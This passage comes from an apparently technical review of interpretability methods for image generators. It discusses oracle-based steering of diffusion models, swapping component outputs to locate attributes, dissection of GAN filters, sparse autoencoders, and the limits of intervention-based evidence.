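They also used the oracle to steer the generator. For each of eight attributes, such as "pencil sketch", they trained a small set of additional weights for the diffusion model until the oracle gave the answers they wanted. A separate judge then assessed the finished images. With a tight limit on how much an image could change, 40.6% of attempts succeeded, compared with 16.8% for Concept Sliders, which trains similar weights from pairs of prompts. With the loosest limit, the figures were 81.2% and 75.8%. That gap could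 be due to chance, since there were only 32 prompts per attribute.

In the last experiment, the researchers looked for the parts of the diffusion model that determine an attribute. They generated pairs of images from the same noise, with prompts that differed only in the attribute, such as a red or a blue door. They used gradients through the oracle to score each of 1,375 components by its influence on the oracle's answer. They then replaced the highest-scoring components' outputs for one image with those for the other. Swapping four components changed the attribute in 56.2% of the 80 test pairs, compared with 7.5% for four random components. Swapping 32 changed it in 86.3%, compared with 12.5% for 32 random components.

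Components in the earliest layers scored highly for every attribute, so the four that scored highest for "wetness" are not four components specific to wetness. Yamamoto and colleagues also chose pairs with easily visible differences, and used language models as judges without checking their judgments against people's.

### The advantages of leaving the generator alone

Post-hoc methods work on generators that others have already trained. Härkönen and colleagues said they did not train a new, disentangled GAN because a general model like BigGAN needed more computation than almost any researcher had available. The advantage of using existing models is greater for diffusion models. Bernold and colleagues trained only a small B-cos model, while Shabalin and colleagues could examine the already trained Flux 1.

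Unedited images also keep their original quality, unlike those from the interpretable GAN or CB-AE. An analyst can later ask a new question or use a new list of concepts.

The analysis can still take a lot of computation. Training the oracle for a single denoising step took 8.5 to 9 days on an A100 graphics processor, nearly as long as Ismail and colleagues took to train a complete diffusion model with a concept layer on older processors. Post-hoc methods also need access to a generator's activations, so outsiders can't apply them to one that a company offers only as an online service.

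### Missing features and imperfect dictionaries

The generator may have no separate feature for the concept a user wants. Wu and colleagues found no single setting for 10 of their 26 attributes, and an analyst who leaves the generator unchanged can't add one. A generator with a concept layer is at least trained on every concept in its list, although the low steerability scores show that this training often fails to make the concepts controllable.

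Labels limit what the analyst can find. In the living-room generator, people agreed on descriptions for 47 filters that the automatic method of *GAN Dissection* did not label confidently. One drew the white bars at the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures, for which the segmentation network had no category. Another filter seemed to match sofas in its top 20 images, but it matched ceilings better over 1,000 images. When the generated images were poor, the segmentation network labeled parts of bedrooms "sky" and "ground".

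Sparse autoencoders are trained without fixed labels, but the number of features, the degree of sparsity and the chosen layer all affect which features appear. The reconstruction error is also hard to interpret. The average error may be small even when a rare object is completely missing from the reconstruction, because an object that appears in one image out of a thousand hardly affects the average.

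An oracle's answers depend on its training questions in a similar way. Its 35.9% accuracy without any activations suggests that it also answers fluently when it has no useful ones. A user can't tell whether a single answer comes from the activations or from what such images usually contain.

### Whether the generator uses the features

A probe may read a concept from numbers that the generator ignores. Interventions that remove something the generator was already using largely avoid this problem. If switching off 20 filters makes the curtains in an image disappear, and switching off 20 others does not, the generator relied on the first 20 to draw the curtains.

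A failed removal is harder to interpret. Suppose a generator draws a chair whenever $a + b > 1$, where $a$ and $b$ are the activations of two filters, and both are 2. Switching off the first filter leaves a sum of 2, so the chair stays, which would suggest that the filter is irrelevant even though the generator had been using both. But in an empty room where both activations are 0, setting $a$ to 2 makes a chair appear, which would suggest that the same filter controls chairs.

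Adding a feature is weaker evidence than removing one, because it can create activations that never occur in normal use. The result may then show how the later layers respond to unusual input rather than how they normally generate images. Yamamoto and colleagues reduce this problem by swapping component outputs between real runs of the same model, although the combination is still artificial.

The effect also has to be specific. Härkönen and colleagues show that even a random direction in StyleGAN's $w$ space changes both pose and appearance, so a visible change alone is weak evidence that a direction controls one attribute. Zhou describes a method that trains about a hundred candidate directions, moves the latent code along each, and keeps those that most increase a classifier's score for the intended attribute. This shows that a direction affects the attribute, but not that it leaves other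 attributes unchanged.

Even a clean intervention tests only the features that someone has found. Switching off the tree filters can show that they draw trees, but the generator may have other tree features that the segmentation network, the dictionary or the questions missed. In the living-room generator, people did not agree on a description for 311 of the 512 filters, and these filters also contribute to the images.
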